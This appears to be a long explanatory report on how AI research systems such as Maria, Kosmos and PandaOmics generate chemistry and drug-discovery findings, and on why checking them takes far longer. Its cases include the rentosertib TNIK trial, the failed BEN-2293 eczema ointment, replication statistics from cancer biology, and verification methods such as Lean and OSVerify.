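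To diagnose a failed reaction, a chemist first adds a known amount of the product and confirms that the instrument can detect it. She then checks what is in the reaction vessel. Unused starting material suggests that the reaction was too slow, while an unexpected product suggests that a different reaction happened faster. If a known reaction works in the same mixture and the new one still fails at several temperatures and with different reagents, the idea itself is the likely problem. Because there is always another condition to change, the team should decide in advance how many fixes it will try.

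### After the ingredient was replaced

For the next automated round, the chemists told Gemini and Maria to replace the problem ingredient and adjust other conditions. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In one of the last rounds, six of seven reactions worked in a single vessel.

These results show that the idea can work, but not how much of the improvement came from the new ingredient, because other conditions changed too. A well in the 96-well round could count as a success with very little product, so the 39 per cent success rate isn't a yield. A chemist who wants to use the reaction needs to know how much product each starting material gives. Six out of seven is encouraging, but the 95 per cent range for the true rate is wide, from about 49 to 97 per cent.

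Inc. Russia reports that the project made 52 compounds, of which 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. Catalogues list only what companies sell, so someone may already have made those 39. A-Lab's developers had the same problem when they described materials missing from their own data as novel. The method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative, but its industrial performance is untested.

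In an earlier Maria project, announced in June 2026, Molecule.one and OpenAI reported improving a different reaction, based on 10,080 automated runs. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, chemists then repeated the reaction by hand at ordinary laboratory scale with 14 representative pairs of starting materials. Yields rose for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, said that yields from microlitre-scale reactions tend to be lower than those from larger runs. The microlitre-scale figures are therefore a rough guide to what a chemist would get in a flask.

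Someone who plans to rely on the nitrogen reaction should do the same with a few of the 52 compounds, preferably in another laboratory, and should confirm the structure of each product. Laboratories that run hundreds of tiny reactions usually identify products by their mass, but two molecules with the same atoms connected differently have the same mass. Nuclear magnetic resonance shows which atoms are connected, but it usually requires a few milligrams of purified product, and a well of a few microlitres is likely to provide less than that.

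## Rentosertib: from an AI-nominated target to a clinical trial

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that gradually scars the lungs. It blocks a protein called TNIK, which Insilico Medicine's PandaOmics software ranked as the best target for a new treatment. PandaOmics ranks genes, while a company team chooses the settings, plans the experiments and runs the trials, so it isn't an autonomous research agent like Kosmos or Robin. The case is useful because the team has published the later stages of the work, including a trial in patients.

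Half of untreated IPF patients die within two to three years. Two approved drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but don't reverse it.

### How the software ranked TNIK

TNIK is a kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate groups to them. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe how it came out on top:

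1. The team loaded molecular data from the tissue of IPF patients, along with text from papers, grant applications and clinical trials.
2. PandaOmics scored each gene in several ways. One score reflected how much the gene's activity changed in diseased tissue, and another how closely its protein was connected to proteins already linked with the disease. A third worked backwards from the changed genes to regulators that could have caused the changes.
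3. The team limited the list to kinases that a small molecule could probably block and that few researchers had studied for this disease.
4. TNIK ranked first among the top five.

The platform's result depended on filters that people chose, although Ren and colleagues say it identified TNIK "unbiasedly". A search that allowed other kinds of protein, or well-studied ones, might have ranked a different target first. The later experiments tested only TNIK, so, as with Robin's list of drugs, they can't show whether higher-ranked targets are better than lower-ranked ones.

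The developers checked the ranking method another way, by training it on data published before a certain date and testing whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. This measures how well the software predicts which targets will interest the industry, but many such targets still fail in patients. Ren and colleagues also cite a separate prediction that TNIK is involved in ageing. PandaOmics made that prediction too, so the agreement adds little evidence.

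Ren and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had connected TNIK with several signalling pathways that drive scarring. Another TNIK blocker, KY-05009, had already weakened a scarring-related change in lung cancer cells. The statement by Zuojun Xu, who leads the current trial, that TNIK had "never previously been linked to fibrosis" (Insilico Medicine, 2026) is therefore too broad. The narrower claim is that nobody had studied TNIK as a target for treating IPF.

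### Evidence from tissue, cells and animals

The human tissue evidence came from a dataset of gene activity in single cells. In scarred lungs, TNIK was more active in three kinds of cell, including myofibroblasts, which produce scar tissue. As with gene G in the liver example, this difference could be a result of the disease.

For the cell experiments, the team used TGF-β, a signalling protein that turns fibroblasts into myofibroblasts. In fibroblasts from three IPF patients, rentosertib halved this response at concentrations of 50 to 79 nanomolar. Killing half the cells in a standard fibroblast line took about 3,000 times the effective concentration, so the drug wasn't reducing the response just by poisoning them.

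Rentosertib could still have acted through a protein other than TNIK. Of the 430 kinases the team tested, it blocked TNIK most strongly, halving its activity at 31 nM. But it also blocked several others below 1,000 nM, including TGFBR1, the receptor that TGF-β acts on. A drug that blocks this receptor will weaken a cell's response to TGF-β even if TNIK has no part in it. In airway cells from IPF patients, it took 250 to 400 nM of rentosertib to halve the response, and at these higher concentrations its effects on other kinases are more likely to contribute. Ren and colleagues present this wider activity as a possible benefit. It may help patients, but it makes the experiments harder to interpret.

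The team therefore reduced TNIK without the drug, using short hairpin RNA, which makes a cell destroy the messenger RNA from a chosen gene. With less TNIK, cells responded less to TGF-β, and their gene activity changed in much the same way as with rentosertib. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that TNIK itself matters, although the cells were a lung cancer line rather than fibroblasts. *AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent*, another study of Insilico's drug, found a similar match in ageing fibroblasts.

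In mice with lungs scarred by the drug bleomycin, two weeks of rentosertib reduced the scarred area by more than half at the lowest dose and by more than three quarters at higher doses. Nintedanib did about as well in the same experiment, yet it only slows the disease in patients, so we can't predict from the mouse result how much rentosertib will help people. Rentosertib also reduced scarring in rat lungs, mouse kidneys and rat skin. None of these experiments used animals without the TNIK gene, so they can't rule out that the drug worked by blocking other kinases.

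*TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway* reports that a different molecule, KY-05009, reduced lung scarring in mice after radiation. This provides some support because two molecules with different structures are less likely to block the same unintended proteins.

Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, a post about the patient trial, cites a 2016 study linking a mutation that disables TNIK with intellectual disability. People with such a mutation lack the working protein from before birth, so the risk to an older adult who takes a TNIK blocker may be much smaller, but the link is still a reason to watch for effects on the brain.

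### Dates of the programme

The first two dates in this table are estimates, counted back from late 2021, when the phase 1 trial appeared in a public registry as *A Phase 1, Evaluate the Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of INS018_055* (2021). Insilico Medicine gives 30 months from the start of the project to clinical testing, and Ren and colleagues give roughly 18 months from finding the target to choosing the molecule.

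| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Project starts and software ranks TNIK | About mid-2019 |
| Team chooses rentosertib as the candidate molecule | About the end of 2020 |
| Phase 0, the first human doses | Registered in 2021 |
| Phase 1 in 78 healthy volunteers | Registered in December 2021 |
| Phase 2a in 71 patients | June 2023 to August 2024 |
| *Nature Medicine* publishes the phase 2a results | June 2025 |
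| First patient receives a dose in phase 3 | September 2026 |

In phase 0, healthy volunteers received a tiny dose of 100 micrograms, which let the team study how the body handles the drug. The phase 1 volunteers took up to 120 mg, but for no more than seven days. Most side effects were mild.

### The phase 2a trial

The phase 2a trial took place at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned patients to one of four groups for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug. Seventeen patients took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. About half the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone.

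The trial's primary endpoint, the main result it was designed to measure, was safety. Insilico Medicine reports similar rates of adverse events in all four groups and few serious ones. Buntz (2025) reports in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Nintedanib can cause both, so a reader should compare patients who took it with those who didn't.

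The groups were too small to rule out less common harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 20, there is a 40 per cent chance that none of 18 patients will have it.

The result that attracted most attention was the change in forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. In the group taking 60 mg once a day, FVC rose by an average of 98.4 mL (95 per cent confidence interval for the change, 10.9 to 185.9 mL). In the placebo group, it fell by an average of 20.3 mL (−116.1 to 75.6 mL).

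The interval for the 60 mg group lies entirely above zero, but that alone doesn't show that the drug worked, because patients can improve on a breathing test through practice or chance. This is why the trial had a placebo group. The difference between the two groups was 118.7 mL. Combining their published intervals gives a range for that difference of roughly −11 to 248 mL, which just includes no effect. An analysis that adjusts for differences between patients could give a somewhat different range.

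The team also tested three dosing schedules, and the best of three groups tends to look better than placebo even if the drug does nothing. Patients who took 30 mg twice a day received the same daily dose as the best-performing group, so the first check is to compare those two groups' results. A similar improvement in both would make chance a less likely explanation.

A few odd measurements could also change the result. In two patients, FVC differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment. One of them was in the placebo group, where a 600 mL error in one patient would shift the average by about 35 mL, more than the group's average decline. Insilico Medicine sensibly repeated the analysis without these two patients.

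### Why 12 weeks and 71 patients can't settle it

IPF progresses over years. In earlier trials, patients on placebo typically lost around 200 mL of FVC a year, or less than 50 mL in 12 weeks. That decline is small compared with the variation between patients in this trial, where the change in FVC had a standard deviation of about 180 mL. A short trial also can't show whether an early gain lasts or whether patients live longer.

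If rentosertib's true advantage over placebo were 60 mL, about half the observed difference, a trial comparing 18 patients with 17 would have only about a 15 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant difference. An 80 per cent chance would require about 140 patients in each group.

Other measures from the trial don't resolve the uncertainty. AJMC, a medical news outlet, reports that the quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", though coughing improved in the 60 mg group. Blood levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making collagen, fell most in that group, and patients whose levels fell more tended to gain more lung capacity. But the team measured many blood proteins, and some would probably correlate with lung capacity by chance.

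Another IPF drug, bexotegrast, shows that early results can mislead. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes a phase 2 trial in which it reduced the loss of FVC, and did so more at larger doses. Its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, stopped a larger trial in 2025 after the board monitoring patient safety advised it to.

### Where the drug stands in late 2026

No regulator has approved rentosertib. The phase 3 trial aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. If it divides them equally between drug and placebo, each group will have 160. The primary endpoint is the annual rate of FVC decline, so the trial directly tests whether the drug helps. Xu estimates that approval would take three to four years from the start of phase 3 under favourable conditions, which means 2029 or 2030.

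The Chinese trial won't show whether the drug works equally well in other populations. A second phase 2a trial, in the United States, might have provided some evidence. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a plan for 60 patients, but the trial later became a safety study of 40, according to DecenTrialz's *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Its listed completion date was 28 February 2026. FDAAA TrialsTracker monitors whether sponsors report results on time, and its page *NCT05975983* showed no results for this trial in March 2026, 11 months before the deadline.

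### Is it the target or the molecule?

A drug trial tests two ideas at once: that the target matters to the disease, and that this molecule is a good way to act on it. A molecule can fail because it doesn't reach the right tissue, blocks too little of the target or causes side effects that limit the dose. It can also succeed by acting on something else. To interpret the result, researchers need to know whether the drug blocked TNIK in the patients' lungs:

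| TNIK blocked in the lungs? | Patients do better than on placebo? | What this suggests about TNIK |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It probably matters, unless another effect of the drug explains the benefit |
| Yes | No | Blocking it doesn't help these patients over this period |
| No | Yes | The drug works in some other way |
| No | No | Very little, because the trial didn't test the target |

Drug levels in the blood don't show whether rentosertib inhibits TNIK in the lungs. The fall in COL1A1 doesn't show this either, since any drug that reduces scarring might lower it, including one that acts through TGFBR1. A better test would be to take lung samples from a few patients before and during treatment and measure a protein that TNIK normally modifies.

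If rentosertib works safely, which protein is responsible matters little to a patient, but it matters a great deal to a company planning a second TNIK drug. If the benefit comes from blocking TGFBR1, a drug that blocks TNIK more selectively could fail. Success in phase 3 would therefore be strong evidence that rentosertib works, but weaker evidence that the software chose the right target.

### BEN-2293, which failed in eczema

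The London company BenevolentAI used its own software to look for drug targets for atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema. Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D* reports that the software identified Trk receptors as causes of both itch and inflammation. The company then designed BEN-2293, an ointment that blocks all three Trk receptors. An early trial showed a trend towards a useful effect.

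In the next trial, 49 patients used the ointment and 42 used a placebo ointment for 28 days. BenevolentAI (2023) announced that the trial had met its primary endpoint, which was safety, as in the rentosertib trial. But BEN-2293 didn't significantly reduce itch or the severity of the eczema, and the company had made this trial large enough to test both.

BenevolentAI pointed to a possible benefit in patients with eczema on more than 20 per cent of their skin, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. The p-values came from overlapping analyses of the same patients, so they aren't separate confirmations. A company that examines many characteristics of its patients can also get a low p-value by luck, as with Kosmos's 12 tests in the diabetes study. A new trial in patients with widespread eczema could have tested for the benefit, but by May 2023 the company had decided to stop investing in the drug.

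The failure is some evidence against the target as well as the molecule. The Health Research Authority's *Safety, Tolerability, PK and Efficacy of BEN2293 in mild-moderate AD* reports that skin biopsies showed good absorption, which makes poor delivery a less likely explanation. Signs of improvement in the skin's biological markers weren't significant. But absorption doesn't prove that the drug blocked enough of the receptors in the right cells. The trial counts most strongly against the claim that blocking Trk receptors in the skin for four weeks relieves mild to moderate eczema.

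Trk receptors could still play a part in the disease. *Involvement of Neuro-Immune Interactions in Pruritus With Special Focus on Receptor Expressions* reports that patients with eczema have more nerve growth factor, which activates the Trk receptor TrkA, and more TrkA in their skin cells. However, inflamed skin may produce more of both even if neither causes the eczema.

One failed drug is also weak evidence about BenevolentAI's software, because most drugs that enter phase 2 fail, however their developers chose the target. Fierce Biotech notes that Creabilis had already run a phase 2 trial of a different TrkA blocker in atopic dermatitis. A team reconsidering the target should read those results first, because if that drug also failed, the problem would be more likely to lie with the target than with BenevolentAI's molecule.

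## How the cases compare and why checking takes so long

In most of the cases so far, the software finished its part in hours or days, and people were still checking the result months or years later.

| Case | Time to generate | Time spent checking so far | Checks done | Who did them | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos: SOD2 and flippases | Up to 12 hours a run | About a year since release | Re-analysis; data from other groups | Edison's team and collaborators | Whether the mechanisms hold in the laboratory |
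| Kosmos: radiation genes | Up to 12 hours a run | Not reported | Comparison with random genes | Two outside researchers | Whether CDO1 works in new cell lines |
| Co-Scientist: cf-PICIs | Two days | Years, before the run | Laboratory experiments | Imperial College London | Whether cf-PICIs also spread by conjugation |
| Virtual Biotech: B7-H3 | Not reported | Years, mostly before the run | Trials of similar drugs | Drug companies | Whether the system's own design works |
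| Claude: ART | 21.5 hours | Weeks since the announcement | RNA measurements; published infection data | Anthropic | What ART does |
| Robin: ripasudil | Under 2 hours a cycle, without laboratory work | About 18 months since the preprint | Bead uptake in a cell line; tests in donor cells | FutureHouse and collaborators | Whether it helps a living eye |
| A-Lab: 36 compounds | 17 days, including synthesis | More than two years | Re-analysis of X-ray patterns | Outside chemists, then the developers | How many are new to science |
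| Maria: nitrogen removal | About 3 days | About 4 weeks | Automated rounds and tests by chemists | Molecule.one | Yields at ordinary scale |
| Rentosertib: TNIK | Not reported separately | About 7 years | Cells, animals, early trials | Insilico Medicine and hospitals | Whether it slows the disease over a year |

Most of the checking times are calendar time, and nobody worked on the finding for all of it.

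In every case people chose the broad question. Only the cf-PICI explanation has strong experimental support, because the experiments were done before the run. The cases differ most in what the next check requires. Nusrat and Nusrat tested the radiation hypotheses with public data and a computer, whereas the rentosertib trial needs 320 patients and a year of treatment for each. BEN-2293, the eczema ointment, is the only case in which checking has ended a programme.

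### Where the time goes

The best measurements of these delays come from a project that didn't involve AI. Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. It completed only 50, from 23 papers (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). The original papers supplied the hypotheses, so the project spent its time checking them.

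| Phase | Papers entering | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the experiments | 53 | 30 weeks |
| Peer review of the plan | 32 | 19 weeks |
| Preparing | 29 | 12 weeks |
| Running the experiments | 29 | 90 weeks |
| Analysing and writing up | 29 | 24 weeks |
| Peer review of the results | 18 | 22 weeks |

The phases add up to 197 weeks, or nearly four years. The project was stricter than most, because reviewers had to approve each plan before the experiments began. A company that checks a finding privately could skip both rounds of peer review and save 41 weeks.

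The first cause of delay is a shortage of expert attention. In Hard Fork's *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), a podcast interview, Sam Rodriques says that scientists who receive a Kosmos run must first spend a long time reading and understanding it. By the estimate given earlier, redoing the analyses behind one report takes six to nine working days. The cancer project also needed the original researchers' help, because the 53 papers didn't describe any of the 193 experiments in enough detail to repeat it. The researchers were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments, and unhelpful or silent for 32 per cent.

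Missing data caused further trouble. Only 2 per cent of the experiments had any public data, and for 68 per cent the team got none even after asking. An AI research system that attaches its data and code to every statement avoids much of this problem, but only for the computational part of the research. Its records won't include the small adjustments that make a laboratory procedure work unless somebody wrote them down.

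Samples and reagents can take longer to get than the experiment takes to run. For 136 experiments, the project asked for materials that weren't on sale, and the original researchers agreed to share them for 94. Even then, the materials didn't always arrive. One group was willing to send a plasmid that the team needed to put DNA into cells, but after more than a year the institutions still hadn't completed the legal agreement, so the team rebuilt the plasmid from scratch.

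The team must then build an assay, a test that turns the question into something measurable. In one cancer experiment, researchers gave mice tumour cells that were meant to glow, so they could see when the disease had advanced enough to start the drug. The disease advanced, but the cells didn't glow brightly enough to detect. The team had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to find the right timing before it could test the drug.

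Of the 76 experiments the project started, 51 needed changes to a plan that experts had already reviewed, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. One experiment required at least 80 per cent of the tumour cells to carry a particular gene. The team tried new cells, new plasmids and the original researchers' suggestions, but never reached 80 per cent and stopped, so the original claim about those tumours remains untested.

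Cells and animals also need time to grow. Robin's eye cells needed seven days to form a mature layer before anyone could add a drug. The flippase finding came from mice up to 28 months old, so a laboratory repeating it in new animals would have to wait more than two years or get mice that are already old.

Testing in patients takes longer still. Ruxandra Teslo, in an essay extracted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Won’t Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), points to the work of recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, satisfying unclear regulations and shipping temperature-sensitive vials between states. After recruitment, researchers have to wait for the disease to run its course. Chronic diseases develop over years or decades, and the outcomes that matter most, such as disability, appear late. Rodriques gives the extreme example of a drug that completely stops ageing, and he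 thinks it would take about ten years to find out that it worked.

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn that drugs designed for narrow groups of patients could make recruitment harder, because fewer people would be eligible for each trial.

A failed round adds its whole duration to the schedule. After Maria's first 384 reactions failed to test the idea properly, the chemists had to find the cause before they could plan another round. Suppose each round takes three months and has a 40 per cent chance of giving a usable answer. The team would need 2.5 rounds on average, or seven and a half months. The chance that the first three rounds all fail, leaving the team without an answer after nine months, is 22 per cent.

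Finally, some steps have to happen in order, however many people work on them. A team can run hundreds of reactions side by side, but it needs the results of the first round to design the second. It also needs the cell experiments to choose a sensible dose for animals, and the animal experiments to choose a safe dose for people. A team could start the animal study early with a guessed dose, but a wrong guess could waste the animals and several months.

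### How the effects shrank

The cancer project also shows why a team can't skip these checks. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared 158 replicated effects with the originals. An effect is one measured comparison, such as whether a drug shrank tumours or lengthened survival. Among the effects originally reported as positive, the median size was 85 per cent smaller in the replications, and 92 per cent of the replicated effects were smaller than the originals.

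For 97 of the positive effects, the team could compare statistical tests. In the replications, 43 per cent were significant in the same direction, whereas about 87 per cent should have been if the original results were accurate. The team also combined five standards of success and counted a replication as successful if it met at least three. By that measure, 40 per cent of positive effects and 80 per cent of null effects held up, or 46 per cent overall. (A null effect is a result in which the original researchers saw no meaningful difference.)

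Two drug companies had reported even lower success rates, 25 per cent at Bayer and 11 per cent at Amgen, but they published too little detail for outsiders to judge why.

A smaller effect also requires a larger follow-up experiment. The number of samples needed to detect an effect rises with the inverse square of its size, so an effect half as large needs four times as many samples, and one 85 per cent smaller needs about 44 times as many. A team that planned for 10 mice in each group would then need more than 400 in each, and a study with 10 would probably miss the effect.

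These results don't show what share of cancer research is false. The 50 completed experiments weren't a random sample of the 193, and a replication can fail because of an unnoticed difference in method. The papers date from 2010 to 2012, and some journals have improved their reporting standards since. Kane and Kimmelman (2021) add in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* that the project doesn't show how often early research rejects real effects. But the literature that AI research systems learn from and cite includes many papers like those the project examined, so a finding that agrees with one influential experiment still needs testing.

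### What a one-day analysis saves

Suppose a project needs 6 months of analysis followed by 18 months of checking. An AI research system reduces the analysis to one day. The whole project falls from 24 months to about 18, so it takes a quarter less time and runs about a third faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original time that the new tool affects, and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share. The analysis took a quarter of the time, so *f* is 0.25. Cutting it from six months to a day makes *s* about 180, which gives an overall speed-up of 1.33. An instant analysis would give almost the same speed-up. To halve the original 24 months, the team would also have to cut the checking from 18 months to 12.

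If software had done all the analysis and writing instantly in the cancer project, the average time would have fallen from 197 weeks to 173. If it had also designed the experiments and replaced both rounds of peer review, the average would have fallen to 102 weeks, nearly all spent in the laboratory.

However, AI could save much more time by choosing better findings to test. Suppose one in four candidates is true and a team tests them one after another. At 24 months each, the team spends an average of 96 months per true finding. Faster analysis alone reduces this to 72 months. If the AI also chooses candidates well enough that half are true, the average falls to 36 months. It is uncertain whether current systems choose that well, because neither the Robin project nor the rentosertib programme compared high-ranked candidates with low-ranked ones.

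### The queue for the laboratory

The calculation so far assumes that the laboratory can start each check at once. If a system produces ten findings a month that deserve an experiment and the laboratory can test two, 96 will be waiting after a year. At two a month, the last of them will wait four years. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to happen widely as hypotheses come to take almost no effort to generate, with the backlog moving to the laboratory bench.

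Testing a finding already costs far more than generating one. The cancer project spent about $53,000 on each completed experiment. At the 2025 price of $200 a run, the same money would buy 265 runs of Kosmos, which would report roughly 800 to 1,060 discoveries. Rodriques defends the price by pointing out that scientists often spend $5,000 or $10,000 gathering the data they give Kosmos. That is a fair argument for buying a run, but scientists would still need money to test what it reports.

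A team might use an automated checker to shorten the queue, but a checker that works well at first may become unreliable as true findings get rarer. Suppose it accepts 80 per cent of true findings and 5 per cent of false ones:

| True findings among 1,000 | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Share of accepted findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 50 | 40 | 48 | 54% |
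| 10 | 8 | 50 | 86% |

The checker is the same in every row. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) call this a contamination trap in *NOVA*. In their mathematical model, a system keeps the findings its checker accepts and learns from them. Once the easy discoveries run out, even a checker that accepts only a small share of false findings can let in errors faster than new knowledge. This is a theorem about a simplified system, not a measurement of a real one, but the arithmetic applies to any team that repeatedly searches the same dataset.

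### How much faster checking could become

Rodriques, who runs both FutureHouse and Edison Scientific, agrees that clinical trials are the final bottleneck in medicine. On Hard Fork, he said researchers can cure an enormous number of diseases in mice. Even without regulation, he said, trials in people would be slow, because a company has to manufacture enough pure drug for a human body, find doctors and willing patients, give the doses and wait. He called curing all diseases within ten years "crazy", though he finds thirty years plausible. He also thinks some problems, probably including Alzheimer's, can't be solved by reasoning alone because nobody has collected the necessary facts.

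Rodriques's case for AI depends mainly on better choices. Trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and he doubts that companies plan them using everything already known. If AI finds useful evidence in existing data, companies could run better trials, even if each one takes as long as before. This is the same saving as in the example where one in two candidates is true. Rodriques sells such a system, so he has an interest in the argument, but he was candid about the limits.

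Redoing the analyses behind a Kosmos report takes far longer than the run that produced them. He told the hosts that checking work is always much faster than producing it, which is true if a human did the original analysis but not if Kosmos did. His comparison also leaves out laboratory work.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has speculated that clinical trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In the original essay, Teslo replies that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier. She also describes a circular problem, in which AI needs rich human data, especially from small early trials, before it can design the better drugs that are supposed to shorten trials. Slow trials therefore limit the quality of drug candidates as well as the speed of testing them.

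Amodei is right that a more effective drug can make a trial smaller, since a large effect is easier to detect, but researchers still have to wait for a slow disease to progress. Biomarkers might shorten that wait, and Rodriques concedes that they are one way his forecast could be too cautious. A biomarker is a measurement, such as the level of a protein in the blood, used as an early sign of a later outcome. But researchers first have to show that changing the biomarker improves the outcome, which usually requires long trials. In the rentosertib trial, a protein linked to scarring fell within 12 weeks, but nobody yet knows whether patients whose levels fell live longer.

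The history of testing costs partly supports both sides. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so a slow and expensive measurement can become cheap. But the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computing and faster screening.

One proposal is to connect the software directly to the laboratory. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes A-Lab as a "lab in the loop", in which software interprets each result and proposes the next experiment. In biomedicine, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues similarly want AI to review its hypotheses continually as results arrive and to record the hypothesis behind each result, while scientists choose the experiments. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, reports a discussion among researchers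 who also preferred connecting AI more closely to laboratory instruments to having an AI scientist work alone.

A closed loop removes the days when nobody is acting on a result. This helps more when the experiment itself is short. Suppose people usually take a week to read one result and plan the next test. For a chemical reaction that takes a day, removing that week cuts each round from eight days to one. For an animal experiment that takes 90 days, it cuts each round from 97 days to 90, or about 7 per cent. Closed loops should therefore help chemistry and materials science far more than the study of slow diseases.

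*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that current systems would also use such a loop badly. Its authors attribute this to how developers train and deploy the models, so they don't expect bigger models or more tools to fix it. Two of their arguments bear on how long checking takes.

The first problem is that published papers leave out some of what chemists know, such as which recipes work only after unwritten adjustments and which materials several groups have tried and quietly abandoned. A model trained on papers lacks most of this knowledge, so it may propose experiments that a specialist would expect to fail. Data from failed experiments can help. In 2016, a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making a family of crystals than experienced chemists did. Laboratories could reduce the problem by recording their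 failures in a form that software can use.

The second concerns variety. When the authors asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the answers converged on similar ideas. A laboratory that asks several models for candidates may therefore fill its testing queue with versions of one idea. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the system it reviews. The authors recommend a central register of AI-generated hypotheses, which would at least show how many systems had proposed the same hypothesis and the results of any tests.

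They accept that AI already works well as a partner to scientists, and they don't argue that autonomous discovery is impossible. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman takes a similar view of the speed-up. He agrees that Co-Scientist and Robin did weeks or months of work in hours, but sees no sign of that gain in the productivity statistics.

### Mathematical proofs and alleged errors

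Mathematical results can be checked much faster. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean 4. A program then checks every step and either accepts the proof or reports where it failed, often within seconds. In materials science, calculating a compound's stability takes hours and gives only an approximate answer, and trying to make the compound can take months. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model, many with Lean proofs, which is far more results than anyone could have checked if each had needed a clinical trial.

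*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) tries to use the same check outside mathematics. An AI agent proposes assumptions about the world and writes a Lean proof that its conclusion follows from them. Lean checks the proof, and a scientist reads only the assumptions and the conclusion. In one task, the agent had to predict how long a cup of coffee would take to cool to 60 °C. Two agents each completed four such tasks. The scientist usually read about 30 lines per task, while the complete proofs were usually about 300 lines long.

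This could save a lot of reading, but the tasks were simple and the scientist sometimes had to review several versions. Lean also can't check whether an assumption is true. In the liver example, a proof could assume that human livers respond to gene G as mouse livers do, then conclude that G protects people. Lean could verify that proof in seconds, but testing the assumption would still take years.

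Most scientific arguments don't come as formal proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce the number of wrong solutions that experts have to read. The method is based on the idea that judging one alleged error is easier than judging a whole solution. In tests, a language model shown one correct and one incorrect solution told them apart about 68 per cent of the time. It told a serious error from a minor or imaginary one about 90 per cent of the time.

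Their system, OSVerify, works in three steps:

1. One model divides a solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each.
2. A second model judges whether each alleged error is real and serious enough to make the solution wrong.
3. The system rejects a solution if any alleged error passes that test. Experts review the solutions that remain.

The system is "one-sided" because it sets a fixed limit on only one kind of mistake. It is designed to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a small share of correct ones, such as 5 per cent. Rejecting a rare correct solution could mean losing a discovery, whereas passing a wrong one only wastes an expert's time.

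Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a simpler method in which a model judges the whole solution many times and the system counts the votes. With the 5 per cent limit and the model gpt-oss-120b, these numbers of wrong solutions still reached the experts:

| Wrong solutions reaching experts, out of 100 | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems (Putnam100) | 62 | 30 | 10 |
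| Research-level problems (FirstProof-Eval) | 64 | 42 | 38 |

Across three sets of mathematical problems, OSVerify reduced the number of wrong solutions sent to experts by 46 per cent on average, or 57 per cent after extra training of the second model. If only one research-level solution in 100 is correct, an expert using the voting method would read about 68 solutions to find each correct one. With OSVerify the expert would read about 45, or about 40 with the extra training. That is a useful reduction, but most of the solutions the expert reads would still be wrong.

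The limit on lost discoveries also affects how many wrong results pass. When Nie and colleagues allowed no correct competition solution to be lost, the untrained version had to pass every wrong one. They chose fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve, so stronger models may do better. They also report that OSVerify found errors in published papers that the original authors confirmed.

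Nobody has shown that the method works equally well on biology, where a report can be free of visible errors and still be wrong. If the laboratory in the liver example didn't record that it had processed its scarred and healthy samples at different times, no reviewer could find the problem in the text. The method may still help a team read a Kosmos report. The team could ask a separate model to list possible errors and have a specialist check those first against the notebooks. The specialist would also need to read the most important claims, since the model may have missed the worst error.

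## Deciding whether a finding justifies a drug-target programme

After checking a finding, a team still has to decide whether to spend years and a great deal of money on it. That depends on how likely the finding is to be true, and on whether it would be worth acting on if it were. The team should estimate these separately, because a large possible benefit doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. Even a gene that certainly causes a disease may be useless as a drug target if no molecule can act on it. A doubtful claim about Alzheimer's disease may still deserve a cheap experiment.

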